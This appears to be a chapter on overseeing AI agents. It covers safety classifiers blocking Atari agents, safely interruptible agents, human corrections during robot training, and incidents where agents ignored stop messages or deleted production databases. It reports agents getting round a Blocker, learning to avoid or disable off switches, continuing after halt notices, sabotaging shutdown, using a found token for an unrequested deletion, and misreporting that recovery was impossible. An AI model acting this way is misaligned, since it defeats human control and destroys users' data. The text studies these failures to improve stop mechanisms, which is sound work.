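In Road Runner, the player is a bird that has to escape from a coyote. Agents often learn that dying at the right moment lets them repeat the first level, where scoring is easier than on the second. An early version of the Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the top edge of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote. The Blocker had presumably been trained on too few examples of that position to recognise the danger, and the death rate rose almost to its level without oversight.

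The agent tried many things at random, and the reward reinforced whatever the Blocker failed to stop. This did not require the agent to know that the Blocker existed. A classifier that performs well on recorded moves can therefore do much worse against an agent that keeps learning.

The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the 20,000 frames of training data and retrained the Blocker. Deaths fell by a factor of 20, to the rate in the table. In Pong, by contrast, the Blocker stopped even an agent that had earned rewards for causing the catastrophe.

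### How much human labour blocking needs

Saunders and colleagues estimate the time a person has to spend as

C = t × ρ × N.

Here t is the time the person needs per observation, N is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs, and ρ is the number of observations the person has to watch for each catastrophic one. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, N was 120 and ρ was 166, which gives about 4.4 hours of the person's time.

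Once the agent had learned to avoid the catastrophe, ρ rose to about 100,000. If the person had started with an agent this careful, collecting 120 examples would have taken 110 days of continuous watching, or about 330 eight-hour shifts. A safer agent can make its overseer's job longer because it provides fewer examples of what to block.

For Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player can fall off ledges in many rooms, the researchers estimate at least a year. They suggest using agents that seek out catastrophes early while a person blocks them, or calling the person only when the agent enters unfamiliar situations. The second idea requires a detector that never misses a new danger, and the same requirement limited the drone's fast monitor in the previous section.

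The method also requires an environment slow enough for a person to intervene. Researchers can slow down Pong, but they can't slow down traffic.

### What an agent learns from being stopped

An interruption also affects the agent's reward, which can teach the agent to behave in ways its owner doesn't want. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, give the example of a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6 or carry boxes in from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and whenever the robot is outside in the rain, a person shuts it down and carries it in. If the robot loses half its outdoor rewards this way, its average reward for carrying boxes falls to 0.5. It then learns to stay indoors, although its owner would rather have the boxes brought in.

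A robot could also learn to disable its off switch if that brought in more reward. It could learn this from what happens to its reward after it is switched off, without any fear of being switched off. Newspapers described the work as Google's "big red button", but *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that installing a switch is easy compared with training an agent that doesn't learn to avoid it.

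Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change of policy. In state s, the agent chooses action a with probability

θ × I(s) × π_INT(a|s) + (1 − θ × I(s)) × π(a|s).

The agent's own policy is π, and π_INT is the policy the overseer imposes, such as standing still. I(s) is the probability that the overseer's rule calls for an interruption in state s, and θ is the probability that the agent then obeys.

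The policy π is safely interruptible if it eventually becomes as good as the best policy for the task without interruptions. This must hold for any rule about when to interrupt and any imposed policy, with some schedule on which θ rises towards 1. However often someone has interrupted the agent, it ends up acting as if nobody would ever do so again, so it has no reason to avoid or seek interruptions.

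### Q-learning and Sarsa

Whether an agent meets this definition can depend on one term in its learning rule. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that keep a table of values. The value Q(s, a) estimates how much reward will follow if the agent takes action a in state s. After each step, the algorithms update it as follows:

- Q-learning: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)]
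- Sarsa: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × Q(s′, a′)]

Here r is the reward just received and s′ is the next state. The learning rate α sets how far the value moves, and γ reduces the weight of later rewards. Q-learning uses the value of the best action available in the next state, while Sarsa uses the value of the action the agent takes there, even if an overseer imposed it.

Suppose the warehouse robot can carry one box after another once it is outside, with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5. If nobody has ever interrupted it, it will have learned these values:

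- Carrying a box when outside: 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10
- Going outside, which earns nothing in itself: 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9
- Sorting one box before going outside: 0.6 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.7
- Shutting down outside and starting again indoors: 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1

Now the robot goes outside, it starts to rain, and a person shuts it down. The two algorithms update the value of going outside differently:

- Q-learning: 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 10) = 9
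- Sarsa: 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 8.1) = 8.145

Q-learning leaves the value of going outside unchanged, because carrying a box is still the best thing to do there. With Sarsa, going outside is now worth less than sorting a box first, so the robot stays in. If a person interrupts it in half of its steps outside, Sarsa's values settle at about 5.2 for going outside and 6 for sorting, and the robot permanently prefers to stay indoors.

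Orseau and Armstrong fix Sarsa with a small change to its update. When someone interrupts the agent, the update uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the imposed action. In the example, that action would normally be carrying a box, so the value is again 9.

### What the proof assumes

The results for Q-learning and the repaired Sarsa hold only in the limit of unlimited experience. With finite experience, interruptions can still distort what the agent learns by keeping it away from some situations. The proofs also require a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and learning rates that shrink at a suitable pace. The agent must keep exploring enough to try every action in every state infinitely often.

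To keep exploring, the agent must sometimes ignore a stop command. If an overseer always stopped the robot at the same doorway and it always obeyed, it could never learn what lies beyond. Under one schedule that satisfies the proof, the agent obeys with probability θ = 1 − c / log t, where t is the number of steps so far and c is at most 1. With c = 1, the agent would still ignore about 7% of stop commands after a million steps. A smaller c reduces this share but also leaves fewer chances to explore.

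These assumptions suit a robot that someone carries in from the rain better than one that could kill somebody. If every state is reachable from every other, nothing the agent does is irreversible. An agent that tries every action infinitely often would also try the catastrophic ones, which Saunders and colleagues wanted to prevent from the start. Their penalty is also meant to make the agent learn from being interrupted, whereas safe interruptibility is meant to prevent that learning. An overseer would want a robot to learn from being stopped before it hits a colleague, but not from being brought in out of the rain.

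Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker result for an idealised agent that can cope with irreversible mistakes, but no computer could run that agent. They leave open whether the result extends to policy search, which adjusts the policy directly instead of deriving it from a table of values. This gap is significant because developers often train language models with such methods.

Indifference to interruptions also doesn't make an agent prepare for them. If someone switches a robot off at 2 a.m. every night, it should put down what it is carrying beforehand, but it has no reason to if it acts as though it will never be interrupted. Orseau and Armstrong think that scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution.

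Other researchers have turned the idea into a test. One task in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small simulated worlds, checks whether an agent seeks or avoids interruptions. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) applies the test to language models. The models have to reach a goal past a tile that may shut them down, without avoiding or disabling the off switch.

### Correcting real robots during training

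*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a training system for robot arms. A person watches the robot practise and takes over with a 3D mouse when it gets stuck or is heading for trouble. This interrupts the robot and also shows it what to do instead. The robot begins with 20 to 30 human demonstrations, and it receives a reward only when a classifier labels the camera images as showing a completed task.

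For most tasks, the researchers compared HIL-SERL with a robot that learned by imitating a similar number of human demonstrations and corrections.

| Task | Training time | Success: imitation | Success: HIL-SERL | Time per attempt: imitation | Time per attempt: HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 h | 29% | 100% | 8.3 s | 4.8 s |
| Installing a solid-state drive | 1 h | 79% | 100% | 6.7 s | 3.3 s |
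| Assembling a car dashboard | 2 h | 41% | 100% | 20.3 s | 8.8 s |
| Passing an object between two arms | 2.5 h | 79% | 100% | 16.1 s | 13.6 s |
| Fitting a timing belt | 6 h | 2% | 100% | 9.1 s | 7.2 s |
| Whipping a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 h | 8% | 100% | not given | not given |

The corrections mattered most on difficult tasks. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, the same learning method succeeded in 48% of attempts with the memory card and none with the dashboard. The researchers considered live corrections impractical for a movement as fast as the Jenga robot's, so that robot learned from 30 demonstrations without them. The imitating robot had 50 demonstrations for the same task.

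The intervention rate, the share of time steps in which the person was in control, fell to 0% during training in the tasks for which the researchers plotted it. The person's corrections also became shorter. With imitation, the rate did not fall consistently.

HIL-SERL's update resembles the repaired Sarsa because it uses the action the robot's own policy would choose next, even if a person has taken over. However, the proofs do not cover HIL-SERL, because they assume a finite table of values, while HIL-SERL estimates values with a neural network that has to generalise from limited experience.

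### Credit for a human rescue

When a person finishes the task for the robot, the interruption brings a reward instead of taking one away, so the robot may learn to repeat the behaviour that made the interruption necessary. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a grasp that starts to slip before a person takes over and completes the lift. If the learning method credits the final success to every earlier action, it reinforces the bad grasp.

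Suppose the grasp goes wrong at step 40, the person takes over at step 50 and the lift succeeds at step 100. If success earns a reward of 1, discounted by 1% for each step back in time, the bad grasp would receive a credit of about 0.55. HIL-SERL's developers warn of a related problem. If the person repeatedly completes the task in long interventions, the robot overestimates the value of its situation and training can become unstable.

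*TORL-VLA* (2026) introduces an "intervention-censored critic" to prevent this. A critic is the part of a learning system that predicts future reward. This one does not credit the robot's actions before a takeover for success that came afterwards, so the bad grasp in the example would get no credit for the person's lift.

*Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (Fang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar rule to failures too. After an intervention, only the robot's final stretch of control counts as a success or failure. The robot still imitates the person's corrections, but a later failure does not count against those corrections. On three two-armed tasks with pouches and bags, success rose from 36% to 92%, from 44% to 88% and from 12% to 38%. The researchers changed other parts of the training at the same time, so it is unclear how much of the gain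 comes from this rule.

Another approach is to reduce the credit for the part of the robot's attempt that went wrong. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a model of normal progress to find that part, and also trains the robot directly towards the person's correction. On five tasks, success averaged 82.5%, compared with 58.0% for the paper's own run of HIL-SERL, and the intervention rate averaged 32.3% instead of 47.1%. The 58.0% also shows that HIL-SERL's perfect scores do not carry over automatically to other robots and tasks.

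### What fewer interventions show about safety

A falling intervention rate usually means the robot is getting better at its task, especially if its success rate rises at the same time. It is weaker evidence of safety because the rate also depends on the operator. HIL-SERL's instructions tell operators to intervene often at first and gradually less as the robot improves, so part of the decline is built into the procedure. An operator who has come to trust the robot may also miss more of its mistakes, like the standby drivers of automated cars.

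People often intervene for reasons other than danger. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot and tended to intervene when it stopped making progress. Each participant's action was better than the robot's in only 52 to 70% of their corrections. A robot that moved quickly and steadily towards someone's hand might prompt fewer interventions than one that stalled harmlessly over a screw.

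Some training methods directly reward a low intervention rate. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes an earlier method, RLIF, that gives the robot a negative reward whenever a person intervenes. This is convenient because the person's correction does not have to be good. But a robot could reduce interventions, and so avoid the penalty, either by working properly or by making its mistakes harder to notice.

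A better test is to let the robot work without corrections, somewhere its failures do no harm, and count them. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) measures success without the intervening expert separately from the intervention rate. HIL-SERL's 100 successful attempts at each task are more informative than its intervention rate, but at 95% confidence they are consistent with a failure rate of up to 3%. The trials also measured task completion, so they don't show whether the robot would have stopped for a hand in its way.

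Overseers should also record what an agent attempts while a gate is in place. The Pong agent caused no catastrophes while the Blocker was running, but it kept attempting one about every 80 games. Removing the Blocker because it rarely had to act would have let those moves through.

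## The email agent that did not obey messages to stop

In February 2026, Summer Yue sent an AI agent three messages telling it to stop clearing out her inbox, but it kept going. Yue is the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, where her job is to make AI systems do what people want. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model handle email, manage a calendar and run commands on a computer. It ran on her Mac mini, a small desktop computer, and she gave it instructions from her phone through a messaging app.

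The person watching the Atari agents in the previous section could replace a bad move before it reached the game. Yue sent stop messages, which work only if the model reads and obeys them. An external stop, such as pressing a robot arm's red button or ending an agent's process, works even if the model does neither.

### The messages between 6:00 and 6:03 PM

Yue described the incident on X, and Willison (2026) reproduced her posts and a screenshot on his blog. She had first tried the agent on a small "toy" inbox, where it worked well. She then asked it to check her real inbox too and suggest what to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to". According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, the agent was already archiving old email from other accounts at her request.

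The agent's commands appeared in the chat on Yue's phone. One contained a comment describing a "nuclear option" of trashing everything older than 15 February that was not on a list of emails to keep. At 6:00 PM Yue asked what the agent was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. Futurism's *Safety Last* places another command between the last two messages, with a comment about looping until everything old was gone. Yue then ran to the Mac mini and, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, killed all the processes on it.

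Yue took about a minute from her first question to detect the problem and decide to stop the agent. Because her messages had no effect, stopping it took another two minutes plus the time she needed to run to the computer. Stopping was safe because a half-sorted inbox does no harm while its owner looks at it.

### How many emails the agent removed

The number of emails affected is uncertain. TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions, wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026) gives a figure of more than 200, whose origin cannot be traced. The Daily Star reports that the agent afterwards said it had trashed and archived hundreds. *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the researcher Kate Crawford told a technology congress that the agent had deleted the entire inbox, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*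 (2026) records only an attempt to delete emails. "Hundreds" seems the best estimate, although it comes from the agent that made the mistake.

Yue could probably have recovered most of the emails. The commands were for Gmail, which normally keeps deleted emails in the trash for 30 days, and archiving an email only removes it from the inbox. The archived emails may have been harder to sort out, because they would have been mixed with those she had archived herself. Neither Tom's Hardware nor the AI Incident Database mentions whether she got anything back.

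### How compaction removes an instruction

A language model can process at once only a limited number of tokens, which are words or parts of words. An agent reading a large inbox soon approaches this limit, and the harness then compacts the conversation by replacing its older part with a summary. Yue wrote that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and that the agent lost her original instruction in the process. If the summary kept the task of clearing out old email but left out the condition, that would explain the agent's later commands.

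This is Yue's own diagnosis, and the posts on Willison's blog do not include the summary. When she later asked the agent what had happened, it said it remembered her rule and had broken it. Its answer is weak evidence against her diagnosis, because her question may have reminded the agent of the rule.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) reproduces the effect in an inbox experiment modelled on the incident. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email without permission before compaction. The harness then compacted the conversation at 100,000 tokens, and a scripted message told the agent to continue but did not permit it to delete anything. The agent deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions after this. Repeating the rule about permission in that message reduced the number to 13.

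*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested seven models in 1,323 episodes. Compaction raised the share of episodes with a broken rule from 0% to 30% on average, and to as much as 59%. Agents broke the rule in 38% of cases when the summary had dropped it and never when the summary had kept it. The effect was 8.3 times larger for an organisation's own policies than for general safety norms. This is unsurprising, because a model can learn in training not to help build a bomb, but only Yue can tell it that she wants to approve deletions.

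Chen's remedy is to have the harness copy the rule over unchanged each time it compacts the conversation. This took about 47 tokens and brought violations back to 0%. The 13 sessions in the inbox experiment suggest this remedy won't always be enough, since those agents had the rule in their context again and still deleted emails. OpenClaw also has a memory file that survives compaction, and after the incident the agent said it would make Yue's rule permanent.

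All these remedies still depend on the model following a written rule. Yue had asked only for suggestions, so an agent with permission to read her email but not move or delete it could have done the job.

### Not delivered, not read or not obeyed

TechBriefly and Futurism describe the agent as ignoring Yue, which assumes the model read her messages. The messages may instead have failed to reach OpenClaw, or have reached it and waited in a queue. Failed delivery is the least likely explanation, because the agent's commands were reaching her phone, although that doesn't prove her messages were reaching OpenClaw.

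OpenClaw already had an external stop that worked from a chat. *Slash commands*, a page of its documentation packaged on 20 February, lists the command /stop. The harness also recognised a message as a request to stop, without involving the model, if it consisted only of "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" or "interrupt". *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, a change to OpenClaw's code, shows that the old list contained only these six words. Sending "stop" should therefore have ended the run, but the harness treated "STOP OPENCLAW" as ordinary conversation.

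The model probably did not see Yue's three orders, sent as ordinary messages, while it was working through her inbox. According to *Streaming and queue mode*, a third-party guide from March 2026, OpenClaw's default setting, "collect", held all incoming messages until the agent had finished its current run. Yue's settings are unknown, but if she used this one, the model could neither obey nor disobey her orders during the run. Under the alternative setting, "steer", the model would have received the messages between commands, and carrying on would have been disobedience.

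Better training could help only with the last of these problems, since a model cannot obey a message that is still in a queue.

The developers quickly made a code change that added more than a dozen phrases to the list, including "stop openclaw" and "stop don't do anything". The change's tests still required the program not to treat "do not do that" as a stop, but the OpenClaw (2026) release notes for the version numbered 24 February include that phrase. The program also began to accept exclamation marks and stop words in other languages.

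A message such as "stop deleting my emails" still doesn't match, because the phrase must stand alone. This rule keeps a request like "stop using bullet points", which only asks for a change to the text, from ending the work. But stopping an email agent needlessly does little harm, so by the calculation in the section on humanoids, it should stop even if only a small share of such messages are meant as emergency stops. The red button on a robot arm avoids this ambiguity because pressing it can only mean "stop".

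### What a message now does to a running agent

OpenClaw has since made "steer" the default. OpenClaw's *Command queue* and its other documentation describe these ways to intervene:

| What the user does | What happens to the run |
|---|---|
| Sends an ordinary message, with the default setting "steer" | The model normally reads it after the current tool call or batch of calls |
| Sends an ordinary message, with "followup" or "collect" | The message waits until the run has ended |
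| Sends an ordinary message, with "interrupt" | The harness aborts the run and starts on the new message |
| Sends /stop or a listed phrase | The harness aborts the run, clears queued messages and stops sub-agents |
| Enters "openclaw gateway stop" on the computer | The program that runs the agents shuts down |

The default is an improvement, but an ordinary message may still arrive too late. According to OpenClaw's *Steering queue*, a message doesn't interrupt a tool call that is already running. If the model has started several calls in parallel, all of them run before it receives the message. A script that loops through an entire inbox can be a single call, so the model might receive a message to stop only after the script has trashed the last email. The web interface now has a "Send now" link that interrupts some running tools. The same documentation warns that a plain-language request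 to stop doesn't confirm that the run has stopped, whereas a stop command reports the outcome.

### Whether models stop when a message reaches them

In a June 2026 experiment, *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) tested what happens after a request to stop reaches the model. He asked agents to check a server's health by looking up its free disk space, memory use, system load and busiest processes, and to summarise the results. The agents could not change anything. After the first or second command, the agent received a notice saying that the operator had halted the operation and that it should issue no further commands.

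The notice appeared either at the end of a command's output or as a message in the conversation. Munirathinam tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, running five trials for each combination of model, timing and location of the notice. A later test on GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash repeated the command-output version, with the notice always appearing after the second command.

| Model | Where the notice appeared | Trials | Agent mentioned the halt | Agent stopped |
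|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | Command output | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | Conversation | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, later test | Command output | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, later test | Command output | 20 | 19 | 16 |

The two OpenAI models never stopped, regardless of the timing. They ran about 2.5 more commands on average, roughly the rest of the task. When the notice appeared in the conversation, they typically finished the check and then mentioned that someone had asked them to halt. Gemini stopped in most trials, and it wasn't just finishing early, because it completed the check in all ten trials that had no notice.

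Munirathinam also tested a notice at login asking automated agents to leave. GPT-4o-mini left in all 20 trials, although it never stopped once it had started working. Gemini left in only 11 of 20, so it obeyed the notice less often than it obeyed a halt message during the task. An overseer therefore can't assume that a model that behaves well at the start will stop later.

Finally, Munirathinam added an external stop. A program in the harness searched the result of each tool call for the halt notice and, if it found one, ended the run before the model could respond. It worked in all 120 trials with six models on a simulated task, and stopped none of the 60 runs without a notice. The 120 successes follow from the design, so they show mainly that the program had no bugs. Without the program, the same models stopped in 28 of 120 trials. Gemini stopped in all 20 of its trials, while the other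 five models, including the newer Claude Sonnet 5, stopped in only 8 of 100.

### What a harmless server check can show

Reading a server's memory use does no damage, and the notice gave no reason for the halt beyond the operator's request. A model might finish two harmless commands to deliver a complete report and still stop at once if someone wrote that it was deleting their emails. Munirathinam acknowledges that some agents may have been wrapping up, which counts as a failure to stop in the experiment. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how often an agent would continue in an emergency.

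The result could also be worse in an emergency, because the server check had only four steps and an agent halfway through thousands of emails has much more work left. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini are old models, and newer ones may respond differently. Still, the experiment shows that a model can acknowledge a stop message and continue anyway, which is reason enough not to rely on such messages without testing them.

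Ignoring a halt notice in a command's output may even be right. The output can contain text from strangers, and an agent that obeyed such text could also obey an email telling it to forward passwords. This attack, called prompt injection, gives developers a good reason to train models to distrust what they read through tools. Munirathinam's external stop has a related weakness, because anyone who can place the halt notice in a file could stop an agent that reads it. That would be a nuisance during a server check and could be dangerous if the agent were halfway through a task with no safe place to stop. A stop command should therefore come through a channel that outsiders can't write to.

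### What a usable stop requires

Overseers need to be able to stop an agent from wherever they are. Yue could watch the agent from her phone but stopped it at her computer. Sending /stop from the phone would have worked, as long as the messaging service and OpenClaw's own program were both running. If OpenClaw's program hangs, the user needs another way to stop the agent, such as logging in to the computer remotely or revoking the agent's mailbox access in the Google account.

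The overseer also has to remember the command under pressure. All Things How notes that people confuse /stop, which ends a session, with the command that shuts down the whole program. OpenClaw's web interface has a stop button, which is easier to use than a list of phrases. Yue could probably have found the problem by sending "STOP OPENCLAW" once while the agent was working on the toy inbox.

The stop mechanism must not depend on the model's cooperation, and the agent should not be able to disable it. Munirathinam cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which several models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish their tasks, in up to 97% of trials, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. An agent that can run any command on a computer might also be able to end the program that listens for /stop. Revoking the agent's mailbox access avoids this weakness because Google enforces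 the change on its own servers.

Even a reliable way to stop an agent helps only if someone uses it in time. Yue's agent worked through the inbox over several minutes, so some of the email could still be saved, but a single command can delete an entire database before anyone has read the command.

Finally, the stop has to reach everything the agent has started or queued. A sub-agent can keep working after the main agent has stopped, and a queued message can start a new run. OpenClaw therefore cancels queued work before it aborts the active run, so that nothing from the queue can start in between. Background processes are still a gap, because OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* tells users to stop them by asking the agent to run a kill command, which again depends on the model. Yue avoided that problem by killing every process on the Mac mini.

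## The production database deleted in nine seconds

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Unlike Summer Yue's email agent, it needed only one command to do this.

The company's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent belonged to Cursor, a program for writing code, and ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The database was on servers run by Railway, a hosting company.

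### From a credential error to a deleted database

According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes that is separate from the production environment customers use. The agent ran into a mismatch in its login details and, although nobody had asked it to delete anything, tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the virtual disk on which Railway stores a database.

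To do this, the agent needed a token, which works like a password for programs. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses for its services, and Crane says he didn't know it could also delete volumes. The agent sent the token to Railway's API, which accepts commands from programs, along with the command "volumeDelete" and the identifier of a volume. That volume held the production database. Railway's system deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. Crane says this took nine seconds and also destroyed the backups.

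When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. This is plausible, but a model writes such an explanation after the fact, and it may not describe what caused the action. Futurism also warns that Crane's account relies heavily on the agent's self-diagnosis. The agent said it had broken a rule against destructive commands, but the rule it quoted mentions only commands for git, a program that manages versions of code. Deleting a volume violates the spirit of that rule, but a filter that blocked only the listed git commands would have allowed it.

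### What the companies dispute

Railway confirms the command and the token but disagrees with Crane about the backups. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway writes that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, the website where customers manage their services. Crane had good reason to think they were gone, because Railway's documentation said that wiping a volume deletes all its backups.

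They also disagree about the token. Crane writes that every Railway token gives access to everything. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed and that this one had the broadest access possible, but he concedes that the token creation process didn't make the choice obvious. Each is partly right. Railway's *Public API* explains that a customer can restrict a token to one workspace or one environment. Within those boundaries, however, ordinary tokens can't be limited to certain kinds of action.

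Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, blamed both an old part of the API and a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permitted token, as Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Crane blames both Railway and Cursor, which advertised guardrails against destructive commands. Leib asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment but reports no answer, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) found no statement from either. Crane doesn't mention whether he had set Cursor to ask him before running commands. Knowing this would help establish whether its guardrails failed or were switched off.

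### How PocketOS got its data back

Crane alerted Cooper and another Railway manager on X within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. PocketOS meanwhile restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars and the firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping his customers reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

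On Sunday he announced that Railway had recovered the data. He and Cooper both say the recovery took 30 minutes once they were in contact. Abdelwahab writes that PocketOS got all its data back and that Railway keeps "disaster backups" of every customer's data at another site. It is unclear from the company's statements whether the recovered data came from these or from PocketOS's own backups.

The outage lasted about two days, although the repair took half an hour. Most of that time was spent finding someone who knew recovery was possible and could do it. It is unclear why this took so long. Crane's first post quotes a reply from Cooper, apparently soon after the deletion, but Crane later said that Cooper stepped in "the moment he found out".

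The deletion turned out to be reversible, but a rental firm could at best compensate a customer who had waited at the counter that Saturday while staff searched for the booking.

### Why a faster overseer would not have helped

To meet the timing condition, an overseer would have had to read the command and, within nine seconds of its being sent, recognise that a string of letters and digits identified the production volume. They would also have had to stop the deletion on Railway's servers, because ending the agent's process after it had sent the command would not have stopped the deletion, but Railway's API offered no way to cancel it.

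An overseer can interrupt a series of wrong emails and prevent the rest from being sent, but a single deletion has no later steps to prevent. The overseer could have stopped the agent earlier, while it was searching for a token, but only by recognising that the search was dangerous even though it destroyed nothing. Reading the command before it ran would also have let the overseer prevent the deletion, but that requires an action gate.

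If the deletion had taken 48 hours to become final, a person reacting at normal speed could have cancelled it. Crane raised the alarm within ten minutes, which would have left at least 47 hours and 50 minutes to do so.

### Token permissions and confirmation

A token restricted to the staging environment would have prevented the deletion, because Railway would have blocked it from production. But PocketOS needed this token to manage web addresses, presumably including those of its live services. A token for that job would have needed access to production and could still have deleted the volume. A token that can only change web addresses would be more reliable protection.

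Railway had promised to make the levels of access clearer, but in December 2026 its documentation still listed no such restriction for ordinary tokens. In August, dimau had asked in *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents* for a token that let an agent read data but not change it. The accepted answer was that Railway had none. It suggested instructing the agent to ask for permission first, a written rule like those PocketOS had already relied on.

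Railway also has a connection for agents that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to tools. Users who sign in through the browser can choose which projects the agent may access, and the credentials soon expire. This is safer than keeping a permanent token in a file, provided that no such file is left on the computer where the agent could find it.

Crane wants every destructive command to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself. He suggests typing the volume's name or approving the command by text message or email. Typing the name would stop a careless person, but an agent that can find a token can probably find the name too. An approval request sent to a phone would work better, as long as the agent can't read the phone's messages.

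Railway has only partly adopted this idea. According to its documentation, the MCP server marks destructive actions, and programs that respect the marks ask the user to confirm. A version that runs on the customer's own computer shows a preview and then requires the setting "confirm: true", which an agent could supply itself. The PocketOS agent called the API directly, and the documentation for such calls describes no confirmation step.

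### Separate backups

A backup protects against deletion only if the same command can't delete it too. Railway's *Backups* still warned in December 2026 that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. When someone deletes a volume, the company now delays deleting both the volume and its backups.

Customers can also switch on an archive in a separate storage area. Railway's *Point-in-Time Recovery* describes how it works for Postgres, a widely used database program. The system makes a full copy every week and a smaller copy every day, and continuously records the changes in between. To restore the database to a chosen moment in roughly the past four weeks, it loads the last copy made before that moment and replays the changes up to it. This creates a new database and leaves the damaged one untouched.

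With such an archive, Crane could probably have restored his data without waiting for Railway. But the archive covers only the time since the customer switched it on. Although it is stored separately, anyone who can see the settings of a restored database can also write to the archive, so an agent with a token for the whole account might be able to damage both copies.

### Deletion that takes effect after 48 hours

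Within days, Railway adopted delayed deletion for its API, announcing that deleted volumes would remain recoverable for 48 hours (*Changelog #0288*, 1 May 2026). The dashboard already offered this protection, so the company only had to extend it to the route that programs use.

The delay seems to work. In August 2026, meirelon complained in *Detached volumes can't be deleted* that the API reported a successful deletion while the volume was still there. Railway's support bot replied that the volume was still in its 48-hour delay and that the customer had received a link to restore it. The success message left out the delay, so an agent reading it would have concluded that the data was gone.

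The data survives for those 48 hours, but the database stops running. When another customer tried to reattach a deleted volume, the bot replied that the volume was "effectively frozen" and that only the emailed link could restore it (*Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*, 2026). PocketOS would probably still have gone offline, but only until someone used the link and restarted the service.

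Someone also has to notice the deletion in time. A volume deleted on a Friday afternoon is permanently erased on Sunday afternoon, and a company that is closed for the weekend might not read the email until Monday. A longer delay would help, but it could also inconvenience customers. *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments* describes a customer who couldn't set up a service again because the deleted volume still counted towards the storage limit. That problem is minor compared with losing a production database, but it explains why customers might want a way to skip the delay, which an agent with the same permissions could also use.

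The delay also covers only the deletion of whole volumes. In *Production Data Loss*, muckenhammer-create (2026) reported replacing a volume by accident and was told that it could not be restored if it had been wiped instead of deleted. In September, pernorrgren reported in *Volume data loss* that the tables of a live database were empty. The volume was intact, so there was no deletion to cancel, and the support bot said Railway could not recover the contents because the customer had never enabled backups. An agent that empties a database without deleting its volume can still cause a permanent loss.

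### What Replit's agent said about recovery

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with an agent from Replit. The agent deleted his production database during a code freeze, when it was supposed to change nothing. Lemkin wrote on X that the agent then told him a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, also said the data had been restored, according to eWeek's *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’*.

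Fortune (2025) reports that Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from production ones, improving its rollback system and working on a planning-only mode for its agent. Replit could make these changes because it supplied both the agent and the database. Railway does not control Cursor, so it has to protect its databases against any command it receives. The PocketOS incident also shows that separate environments are not enough if one token gives access to both.

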